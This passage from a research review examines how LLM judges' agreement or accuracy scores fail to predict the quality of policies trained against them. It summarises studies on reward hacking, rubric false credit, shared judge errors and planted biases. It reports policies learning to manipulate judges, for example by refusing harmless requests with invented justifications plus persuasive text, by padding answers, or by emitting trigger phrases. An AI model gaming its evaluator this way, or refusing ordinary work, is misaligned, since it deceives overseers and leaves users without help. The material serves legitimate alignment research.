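The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result depends so heavily on the range of judges included that the same experiment can support opposite conclusions. Among the nine well-matched judges in the first row of the table, the correlation is −0.26, which for nine judges is no evidence of a relationship. Adding the three deliberately poor judges raises it to 0.88. With all 17 judges it is 0.72, and without the three poor ones it is −0.72.

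Comparing judges with similar accuracies weakens the correlation between accuracy and policy quality, even if the underlying relationship stays the same. If the correlation is 0.87 across a broad set of judges, the expected correlation is only 0.40 among judges whose accuracies vary a quarter as much, with the same scatter around the trend line. This effect may explain much of the low correlation in *R-Align* (2026), which compared judges with accuracies between 73 and 76 percent and found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and the performance of the trained policies. A stricter score, which also checks the judge's reasons, had a correlation of 0.95 with performance, so these judges differed in ways that mattered for training but hardly affected their accuracy.

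Developers usually have to choose among the judges that remain after they have discarded the bad ones. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, compared six judges on how well they recognized individual users' preferences. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. Ma and colleagues call these correlations strong, and they were higher than those for earlier benchmarks of the same kind. But with only six judges, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least as high about a third of the time for best-of-16 and about a quarter of the time for PPO.

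The strength and type of optimization also matter. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the starting policy and can choose only responses that policy already writes, which are the kind a validation sample can cover. Zhang and colleagues found that the benefit of judge-guided selection kept growing up to best-of-40, the largest they tried. PPO can teach the policy to write responses that nobody has checked the judge on. KL divergence alone doesn't explain the difference, because best-of-1,280, as Wen and colleagues used it, has a KL divergence of about 6.2, and accuracy still predicted its results better than PPO's.

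The studies also differ in what they count as quality. Malik and colleagues measured correctness in their benchmark and, for the most part, in their final tests, so a judge that recognizes correct answers does well on both. These tests would largely miss a policy becoming more flattering or long-winded while still answering correctly. Zhang and colleagues gave the final grader the same rubrics as the judge, so the final grades miss anything the rubrics leave out. Frick and colleagues' users could notice such faults, but style also influences their votes. Tests on simulated robots avoid many of these problems because the simulator records whether the robot completed the task. In simulation, *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a judge's accuracy on recordings it had not seen and the performance of robots trained with that judge.

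Finally, the validation prompts need to resemble the training prompts. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gains from training, whereas accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted those gains considerably better. Wen and colleagues found a milder effect. As they replaced more of the test prompts with reworded ones, the correlation between accuracy and PPO results steadily weakened, although the correlation with best-of-n results was less affected.

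### From many judges to one

Even a high correlation measures only how well accuracy ranks a group of judges, not whether a particular judge will make the policy better or worse, which is what a developer needs to know before training.

A correlation doesn't depend on the average level of the results. If all nine of Frick and colleagues' policies had scored 50 points lower, every one would have been worse than the original model, but the correlation would be the same, and we could still use accuracy to identify the least harmful judge.

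A correlation of 0.77 also leaves a lot of uncertainty about each judge, because knowing a judge's accuracy reduces the typical error in predicting its policy's rating by only about 36 percent. And the prediction applies to the amount of training in the study. Frick and colleagues trained once on a fixed set of responses, so their result is weak evidence about a run in which the policy keeps generating new responses for the judge to score.

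Rare failures hardly show in a correlation. Suppose accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of 0.87 in a study of 113 judges. If three judges of average accuracy had a hidden flaw that made their policies three standard deviations worse, the correlation would drop only to about 0.78. Most researchers would still call that strong, and the accuracy figures would not show which three judges to avoid.

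## An experiment in which similar agreement led to very different policies

The judges compared in the previous section differed in size, developer, training data and other ways. Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, ran a more controlled comparison. They built all their judges from one series of models, trained them on the scores of one reference evaluator, and varied mainly whether and how each judge reasoned before scoring. Several judges had almost the same agreement figure, but training policies against them gave very different results, and the policy that looked most successful had stopped doing what users asked.

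### The design

The reference evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, gave each response a whole-number score from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues chose it partly because its weights are public, so they could record the reasoning it writes before each score. The evaluator scored about 164,000 training examples, whose responses came from a pool of existing language models. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores.

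Some of these judges output a score immediately. Others reason in writing first, and their training had two stages. In the first, distillation, the judge imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for scoring close to gpt-oss-120b. An exact match earned 1, and a score off by 3 points earned 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. The second stage mainly fixed formatting, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10 percent to under 1 percent. The reasoning judges had at most 8 billion parameters because larger ones cost too much to run.

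The validation sample of 738 examples came from the same collection as the training data. Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies, starting from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, which distinguishes responses more finely than a whole-number score. During training, both the judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

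### Agreement and outcome

Nearly every policy eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with the judge it trained with. The last column of the table shows how gpt-oss-120b rated the same policies late in training. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement | Score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | High |
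| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, distilled from medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, distilled from short reasoning | 79.9 | Low |

No minimum agreement score would have separated the judges whose policies scored well from those whose policies scored badly. A threshold of 85.9, low enough for the 4B distilled judge to pass, would also have passed three judges whose policies scored badly. At 89.5, only the judge with rubrics would have passed, and its policies also scored badly.

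Most of the differences in agreement are small. For numerical scores, alpha compares the average squared difference between the judge's and the evaluator's scores with the value expected by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance value is about 18. A judge with an alpha of 87.8 has 12.2 percent of that, so it typically misses the evaluator's score by about 1.5 points, compared with about 1.6 for a judge at 85.9. With 738 examples, sampling error alone moves an alpha of this size by roughly one point either way, so the check could hardly distinguish most of these judges.

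The 4B distilled judge and the 8B judge trained only by reinforcement learning differ by 0.05 points in agreement. Both reason before scoring and learned from gpt-oss-120b's scores. But the 8B judge had to develop its own reasoning to reach those scores, and policies trained with it learned to write responses that it overrated but gpt-oss-120b did not.

Agreement was a better guide to policy quality among judges of the same kind. Larger judges without reasoning took longer to fail, and their policies reached a higher peak score. To test the effect of reasoning length, Liu and colleagues distilled 8B judges from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at three effort settings. The resulting judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens. As reasoning got longer, agreement rose from 79.9 to 86.0 to 89.3, and the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b generally improved too.

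But reasoning alone wasn't enough. Policies trained with a distilled reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters still declined eventually, although less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size. When the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without training it on gpt-oss-120b's labels, its scores for the policies rose quickly while gpt-oss-120b's rose only a little.

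Rubrics improved the judge's agreement more than they improved the policies. Gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14B judge received the list both while learning to score and while supplying the reward. Before fine-tuning, the rubrics raised this judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, they still added about 2 points, giving the highest agreement in the table, but the policies exploited the judge much as they did without rubrics.

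A smaller experiment used judges that compare two responses at a time. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues tried only 8B judges and the Llama policy. The judge without reasoning matched gpt-oss-120b on 90.0 percent of validation pairs, which would reassure most developers, but the policy trained with it exploited it severely. The reasoning judge matched on 94.8 percent and produced a policy that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, so in this experiment higher agreement did go with a higher-rated policy.

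### What the highly rated policy had learned

Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from the Llama policy trained with the 4B distilled judge. In all of them, the policy refused a harmless request, invented a justification for refusing, and added text to influence the judge's assessment. Gpt-oss-120b accepted the justification and gave the refusals high scores.

There was a hint of the problem in the training curves, where the score from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the policies had by then found a strategy that raised it. But a developer watching the judge and the reference evaluator would have seen both scores rise, as they do in successful training.

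Warning the judges about manipulation did not help. Early trials had produced responses written to manipulate the score, so the prompt told every judge to rate such responses very poorly. After the researchers found the strategy, they rewrote gpt-oss-120b's prompt several times and added rules aimed at this specific pattern, but it still failed to detect the manipulation.

The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's responses with those of a fixed baseline, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge. On the 250 creative writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the 28 established models in the comparison, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4 percent. On 500 harder prompts, mostly technical, the policy scored 39.1 percent, about the same as Qwen3-32B.

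The Llama policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge did better still, scoring 90.8 percent on creative writing and 86.2 percent on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8 percent. It too had learned to mislead the judge, partly about what the user had asked for. These scores are corrected for style features such as length. Without the correction, they were 99.2 and 97.2 percent. The policy that most inflated its benchmark results was therefore trained with the judge that had the highest agreement in its category. The policies that started from Qwen models did not score as high on Arena-Hard.

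*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that an earlier version of Arena-Hard ranked 20 leading models almost exactly as users' votes did, with a rank correlation of 98.6 percent after a style correction. That result covered models people were already using, so it could not show how the benchmark would score a policy that had learned to write for a judge.

"High" in the table means that gpt-oss-120b scored the responses highly, and those scores were wrong in the case that Liu and colleagues examined most closely. Policies exploited both judges, and gpt-oss-120b detected only one of the exploits, so the experiment doesn't show that one judge with agreement near 86 trained a good policy while another trained a bad one.

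### Errors the judge and the evaluator share

The earlier model of a judge's score as quality plus error can be extended to two evaluators:

judge's score = U + S + E

reference score = U + S + F

U is again true quality. S is the error that the judge and the reference share on a response, E is the judge's separate error, and F is the reference's. Training for a high judge score can raise U, S or E. If it raises E, the judge's score rises above the reference score, and a developer can see the gap. If it raises S, both scores rise together, just as they would if quality had improved. Agreement figures don't reveal shared errors either, because they count each one as a correct verdict.

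Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose two judges both give a response 9. The response may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 1 and both judges may have overrated it. The scores are identical in the two cases, and adding more judges that share the error doesn't help. Telling the cases apart requires some outside evidence about quality.

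Distillation probably increased S. A judge that imitates gpt-oss-120b's reasoning is likely to score the same arguments highly, including bad ones. Judges that learned only from its scores had more errors of their own, and the policies exploited those errors. Liu and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion, that supervising a judge's reasoning can work better than supervising only its scores. Both may be true, because a judge with fewer errors of its own is better, but its remaining errors are more likely to be ones the evaluator can't detect.

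Gpt-oss-120b had known weaknesses of this general kind. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it passed 78.0 percent of tests in which a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, compared with 91.7 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI had also trained it with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A model trained this way might be too ready to approve a refusal that appeals to a rule, but that is only a guess, and it wouldn't fully explain why the strategy worked on GPT-4.1.

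However, GPT-4.1 is not a very independent check, since OpenAI developed it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, share a base architecture or are individually accurate.

Judges from different developers can also share a weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou then gave the wrong answers to judges not used in training. A Llama judge accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers written before training and 57 percent of those written after it. For a Gemma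 judge, the rate rose from 76 to 92 percent. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve an answer, the rate still rose from 44 to 55 percent.

These judges were assessing how plausible an answer looked. When the Qwen model had to commit to its own answer before judging, it accepted only 1.2 percent of wrong answers. The shared weakness therefore comes partly from how people use judges, not only from how developers train them. A judge of creative writing can't commit to an answer first in the same way, because there is no single right answer.

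*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Each model chose correctly on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong on 8 percent of pairs, then with this correlation both will be wrong on about 4.8 percent, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were independent. Using one as the reference evaluator for the other would therefore miss about 60 percent of the other's errors.

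The errors of strong and weak models overlap much less. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges, which were wrong on about 11 percent of pairs, and small open-weight judges, which were wrong on about 34 percent. At those rates, a frontier evaluator would miss about 14 percent of a small judge's errors, compared with 11 percent if their errors were independent. This favours the usual design, in which a large evaluator checks a small judge. But the figures come from fixed responses and from judges that had not learned from the evaluator. Liu and colleagues' 4B judge had learned from its evaluator, and it shared a serious weakness with a model about thirty times its size.

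Some of the apparent overlap may come from mistakes in the answer labels, because when a pair is mislabelled, two judges that both get it right are both marked wrong. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.3. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that noise in the measure of quality is indistinguishable from an error all judges share.

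*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reduced this problem by using questions with labels from 100 people each. Nine judges from seven model families answered 1,000 of these questions, which asked whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By a standard formula, the nine judges provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. Many of the questions divided people, so part of the shared error reflects real ambiguity.

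### How far the result extends

Liu and colleagues used no human labels, so the main evidence that the responses were poor is their own reading of them. People can be misled too, but they can easily recognize a refusal to write an ordinary essay as a failure.

The policies had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the judges had at most 14 billion. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may well detect this particular strategy. But a stronger policy might also find a subtler one, so better judges don't guarantee a safe reward signal.

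The main runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy against the non-reasoning 14B judge at four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, and gpt-oss-120b's scores showed similar reward hacking at all four. They don't report such a test for the reasoning judges. A penalty might have delayed the discovery of the strategy in those runs, although a KL limit gives little protection against responses that start out very rare.

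In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained some policies on mathematics problems against a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy, and others against the model it was built from, which had 93.3 percent accuracy. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. The researchers had also taught the starting policies to give some empty answers, which would otherwise have been too rare to study.

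Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found more support for checking a judge in advance. Small policies solved school mathematics problems, and judges assessed their solutions without an answer key. Wang compared how often each judge initially scored a correct solution above a wrong one with how thoroughly it was fooled late in training. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the rank correlation was −0.69, so judges that were more accurate at the start were generally fooled less.

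Even so, judges that performed similarly at the start could later differ widely in how often they accepted wrong solutions. With the smaller policy, three judges from different developers ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 83 to 84 percent of the time, and at the chosen threshold each accepted 27 or 28 percent of wrong solutions. Late in training, the Llama judge accepted 76 percent of wrong solutions, the Qwen judge 86 percent and the OLMo judge 89 percent. For the best judge in the study, a larger Qwen model, the share of wrong solutions accepted rose from 16 to 47 percent with the same policy.

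## Which mistakes a policy learns to exploit

In the school mathematics experiments, several judges came to accept most wrong solutions, but a single verdict on a whole solution reveals little about what the judge got wrong. With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion separately, so researchers can compare each mark with a reference evaluator's. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) made this comparison throughout training. Before training, 10 to 20 percent of the weak judge's verdicts were false credit, meaning that the judge marked a criterion as met when the reference evaluator did not. Late in training, false credit made up 65 to 75 percent of the credit the policy was newly earning.

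### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric for the question "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" might have four criteria:

- The answer states that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can weaken some blood pressure drugs (weight 4).
- It states that combining ibuprofen with some of these drugs can damage the kidneys (weight 3).
- It advises the reader to ask a doctor or pharmacist first (weight 2).
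- It recommends exceeding the dose on the packet (weight −1).

The reward is

(positive weights of criteria met + sizes of negative weights of criteria not met) / (sizes of all weights added together).

Suppose the policy writes: "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure and can have side effects in several organs, so people on regular medication should be careful." Under a strict reading, this answer meets none of the criteria with positive weights, but it doesn't recommend an excessive dose, so the reward is 1/10. A lenient judge that credits everything gives it a perfect score of (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/10. That is higher than the 0.7 for an answer that leaves out the kidneys but covers the other points in full.

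The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training had only positive weights. Faults to avoid appeared as criteria to meet, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements".

### Two judges before training

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts with automatically generated rubrics. Their reference evaluator was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. To choose judges, they compared several candidates' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the starting policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each domain. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

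| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | False credit, medicine | False credit, science | False rejection, medicine | False rejection, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
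| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o-mini served as the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b as the strong one. In each domain, one policy was trained against each judge, with otherwise identical settings. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers still use judges like it.

The panel is itself a substitute for human judgment. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, on answers from older GPT-4 models, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights the "met" and "not met" categories equally. The panel's members scored 79 to 81, gpt-oss-120b scored 80 in both domains, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and about 75 in science. A developer with only the expert labels would have seen a gap of four to six points between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4o-mini, yet training against these two judges produced very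 different policies. Since gpt-oss-120b matched the experts as well as the panel did, it was probably right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the panel.

### Errors among new credits

Every 25 training steps, the judge and the panel graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Mahmoud and colleagues define the exploitation rate as the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three models reject 13 of them, the rate is 65 percent.

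Under GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

These rates are much higher than the error rates in the validation sample, mainly because they have a different denominator:

| False credit in medicine, as a share of | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
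|---|---|---|
| All verdicts before training | 10% | 5% |
| Criteria credited before training (estimate) | 33% | 16% |
| New credits early in training | 39% | 15–21% |
| New credits late in training | 65% | 15–21% |

The estimate assumes the panel accepted 28 percent of the criteria for the starting policy's answers, which is consistent with its scores elsewhere in the study. GPT-4o-mini would then have credited 31.5 percent of the criteria (28 − 6.8 + 10.3), about a third of them wrongly.

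The starting policy's answers meet fewer than a third of the criteria, and even a lenient judge correctly rejects most of the unmet ones. Those rejections raise the agreement figure but add nothing to the reward. Training favours answers that collect more credits, so errors among new credits are better evidence of what the policy is learning than errors among all verdicts.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the number of wrong credits doesn't, because correct new credits become rarer once the policy stops improving. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge stopped improving during training. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the judge's score kept rising. Training with the weak judge therefore improved the policy at first, but the later gains in reward came from the judge's errors.

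Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel scores in medicine, but their exploitation rates also began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A judge can also become less accurate because a better policy makes mistakes that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification*, one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, tested a judge that had no answer key and that no policy had trained against. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models writing them got stronger.

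Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The starting policy scored 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. They report a loss of a quarter, but their scores don't support that. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The fall under the weak judge is small, and they ran each setting only once, but the final gap between the two policies is more than twice that fall.

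*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in its baseline runs, which did not use the paper's method of randomly leaving criteria out of the reward. These runs trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference evaluator. On a difficult subset of HealthBench, the judge's score climbed to 72 percent, while the reference score peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent. A constant bias in either evaluator would shift all its scores by the same amount, so it could not make one evaluator's scores fall while the other's rose.

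By step 600, nearly all the judge's errors were false credit, and it wrongly rejected at most 3.1 percent of criteria. Between steps 400 and 600, it wrongly credited an average of 40 percent of the medical criteria. That was four times the share in the offline check by Mahmoud and colleagues, although the policy, prompts and reference evaluator also differed. Yang and colleagues found that late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. On the science questions, every late answer reached the length limit.

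### Three kinds of lenient grading

To find out what the judges were getting wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong new credits from their four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the judge's explanation and the panel's objections, and described in one sentence what the judge had failed to check. These descriptions fell into three families of similar size, and the vague ibuprofen answer could earn false credit in all three ways:

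- **Partial satisfaction (36 percent).** The judge credits a criterion with several parts when the answer covers only some of them. The ibuprofen answer says that the drug can raise blood pressure, but not that it can weaken other drugs.
- **Implicit content (35 percent).** The judge fills in something the answer never says. It might treat "should be careful" as advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist.
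- **Imprecise matching (29 percent).** The judge accepts a related statement in place of the required one. It might count "side effects in several organs" as a warning about kidney damage.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The policies found more opportunities for the same kinds of error, rather than moving from exploiting ordinary leniency to using stranger tricks.

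The judge's weaknesses here were common from the start, unlike the flaw in the earlier worked example, which affected one response in 1,000 and ruined the policy. A developer could have found these weaknesses by reading the disagreements in the validation sample. Fixing them is harder, because the grading instructions already told every judge to credit a criterion only if the answer met all its parts, and answers that met only some parts were still the largest source of wrong credits.

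The finding about the stable mix has limits. The three families are broad enough to cover most lenient grading, so a policy could develop a new trick without changing the proportions. Another limit is that language models did the sorting and were told not to mention the subject matter.

### A warning sign from the policy itself

The exploitation rate is expensive, since three frontier models must grade every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. For each test prompt, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy with and without the rubric in its prompt:

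gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric.

If these averages are −1.1 and −0.8, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as probable with the rubric as without it. A gap near zero means that the policy now writes much the same without the rubric as it would with it.

The comparison is useful because the answers written with the rubric in view stayed good. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. As long as training teaches the policy to cover what the rubric lists, its ordinary answers should become more like the ones written with the rubric. If the policy learns to exploit the judge instead, this is less likely to happen, and the gap between the two stops closing.

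Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. GPT-4o-mini's own score peaked at or near the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. In the medical runs with this judge, across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's best point would have lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while stopping at the judge's highest score would have lost 0.5 to 1.8 points. Even the larger loss is modest next to the 13 points that the smallest policy had gained, so by the panel's rubric scores, the late stage of training was more wasteful than harmful.

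But the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric. If the rubric describes good answers poorly, the gap can close while the answers get worse.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Even a judge that marked every criterion correctly could reward bad answers, because a rubric lists only some of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues separated this problem from judge error by having the panel of three models compare the starting policy with the medical policy trained under gpt-oss-120b. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of 500 prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4 percent when it rated the same answers without them. Errors by gpt-oss-120b cannot explain this reversal, because it was not a judge in either comparison.

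Without the rubrics, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

The likely cause is that the rubrics reward including things far more than avoiding faults. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify nearly 13,000 criteria. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90 percent of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or other faults carried 9 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

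Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. For a given prompt, answers that met more inclusion criteria had more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error on average and an answer with 30 has three. The rubric gives credit for each additional correct point but seldom deducts any for the errors that come with it.

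The 78.4 percent figure may exaggerate the decline. The models rating without a rubric had instructions to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This matches the difference between the two policies fairly closely. Human readers without these instructions might have minded the length less.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. When the panel judged without a rubric, its majority preferred the starting policy in 57 percent of the HealthBench comparisons that produced a winner under both methods. Yet the trained policy's HealthBench score, which the same kind of model assigned using a rubric written by physicians, had risen by almost half.

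A better judge still reduced the decline in quality, but did not prevent it. In ratings by GPT-5.4 without rubrics, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The better judge therefore removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths in science.

Improving the rubric can help too. Gupta and Joshi report that policies scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained on rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 when trained on rubrics written without one.

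### Planting a bias in the judge

An ordinary judge has many weaknesses, so it is hard to tell why a policy exploits one and not another. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem with a testbed in which a second model adds a bonus for one chosen feature. Because they knew the bias, they could look for the step at which the policy began to exploit it. They defined that step as the point where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses. To check the judge without the bonus, two of the researchers graded responses from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

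The table shows the six runs in which the policy learned to exploit the bias.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Specific layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
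| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. With a ratio of 0.53, if 10 percent of unsuccessful responses contained self-praise, about 5.6 percent of successful ones did.

Features with ratios near 1 generally spread early, and self-praise, which was associated with poor responses, spread late. This makes sense because the reward also includes the judge's ordinary score, so when a feature mostly appears in poor responses, their low scores offset part of the bonus. But there were only six runs, and Wang and colleagues did not separately control how common each feature was at the start.

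Larger bonuses also led to earlier exploitation. When the bonus rewarded particular words in health answers, exploitation began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

Features that are harder to write seem to spread more slowly after the policy discovers them. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the words, the blessing and the self-praise in at least 95 percent of attempts, but the layout in only 66 percent. In most runs, the feature became at least 40 percentage points more common in the 100 steps after exploitation began, but the layout took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent, whatever the size of the bonus.

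Egashira and colleagues studied how common a trigger was and how well it fitted the task. In their arithmetic experiments, they had the checker approve any response containing a chosen three-token phrase, and repeated this for many phrases. They measured a phrase's fit by its conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the phrase would get from an exact checker. The conditional advantage is positive if those responses are usually right.

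Accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage. When a common phrase had a positive conditional advantage, accuracy leveled off early because the policy could receive full reward without improving further. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage often spread along with the correct reasoning they accompanied and had a similar effect. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before the policy could exploit them.

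False credit is most dangerous when the starting policy already triggers it often and the behaviour that triggers it makes answers worse. The checker's overall error rate at the start predicted little, partly because training changed it so fast. In the run where the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, it accepted nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. Gupta and Joshi also conclude from their review that the harm depends more on whether a policy can find and reproduce an error than on how often the judge makes it.

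Language model judges have triggers that nobody planted. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which Gupta and Joshi also review, a policy learned to exploit its judge's approval of generic phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94 percent of its responses became the words "Thought Process:".

Chance also affects which errors a policy finds. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another study in the review, repeated a mathematics training run ten times with different random seeds. In five of the runs, the policy collapsed, usually by settling within about 170 steps on empty answers that the judge approved. A developer who had trained only once would have had an even chance of concluding that the judge was safe.

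## What human raters find after training

In most of the experiments so far, a stronger model or an answer key decided whether training had made a policy worse. When people judge instead, researchers find two failures. In the first, raters come to dislike responses that the judge scores highly, so a new round of human ratings exposes the problem. In the second, raters approve of the trained policy's responses even though they are no better than before training, or are worse, so more ratings from the same people repeat the mistake.

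### Summaries that people stopped preferring

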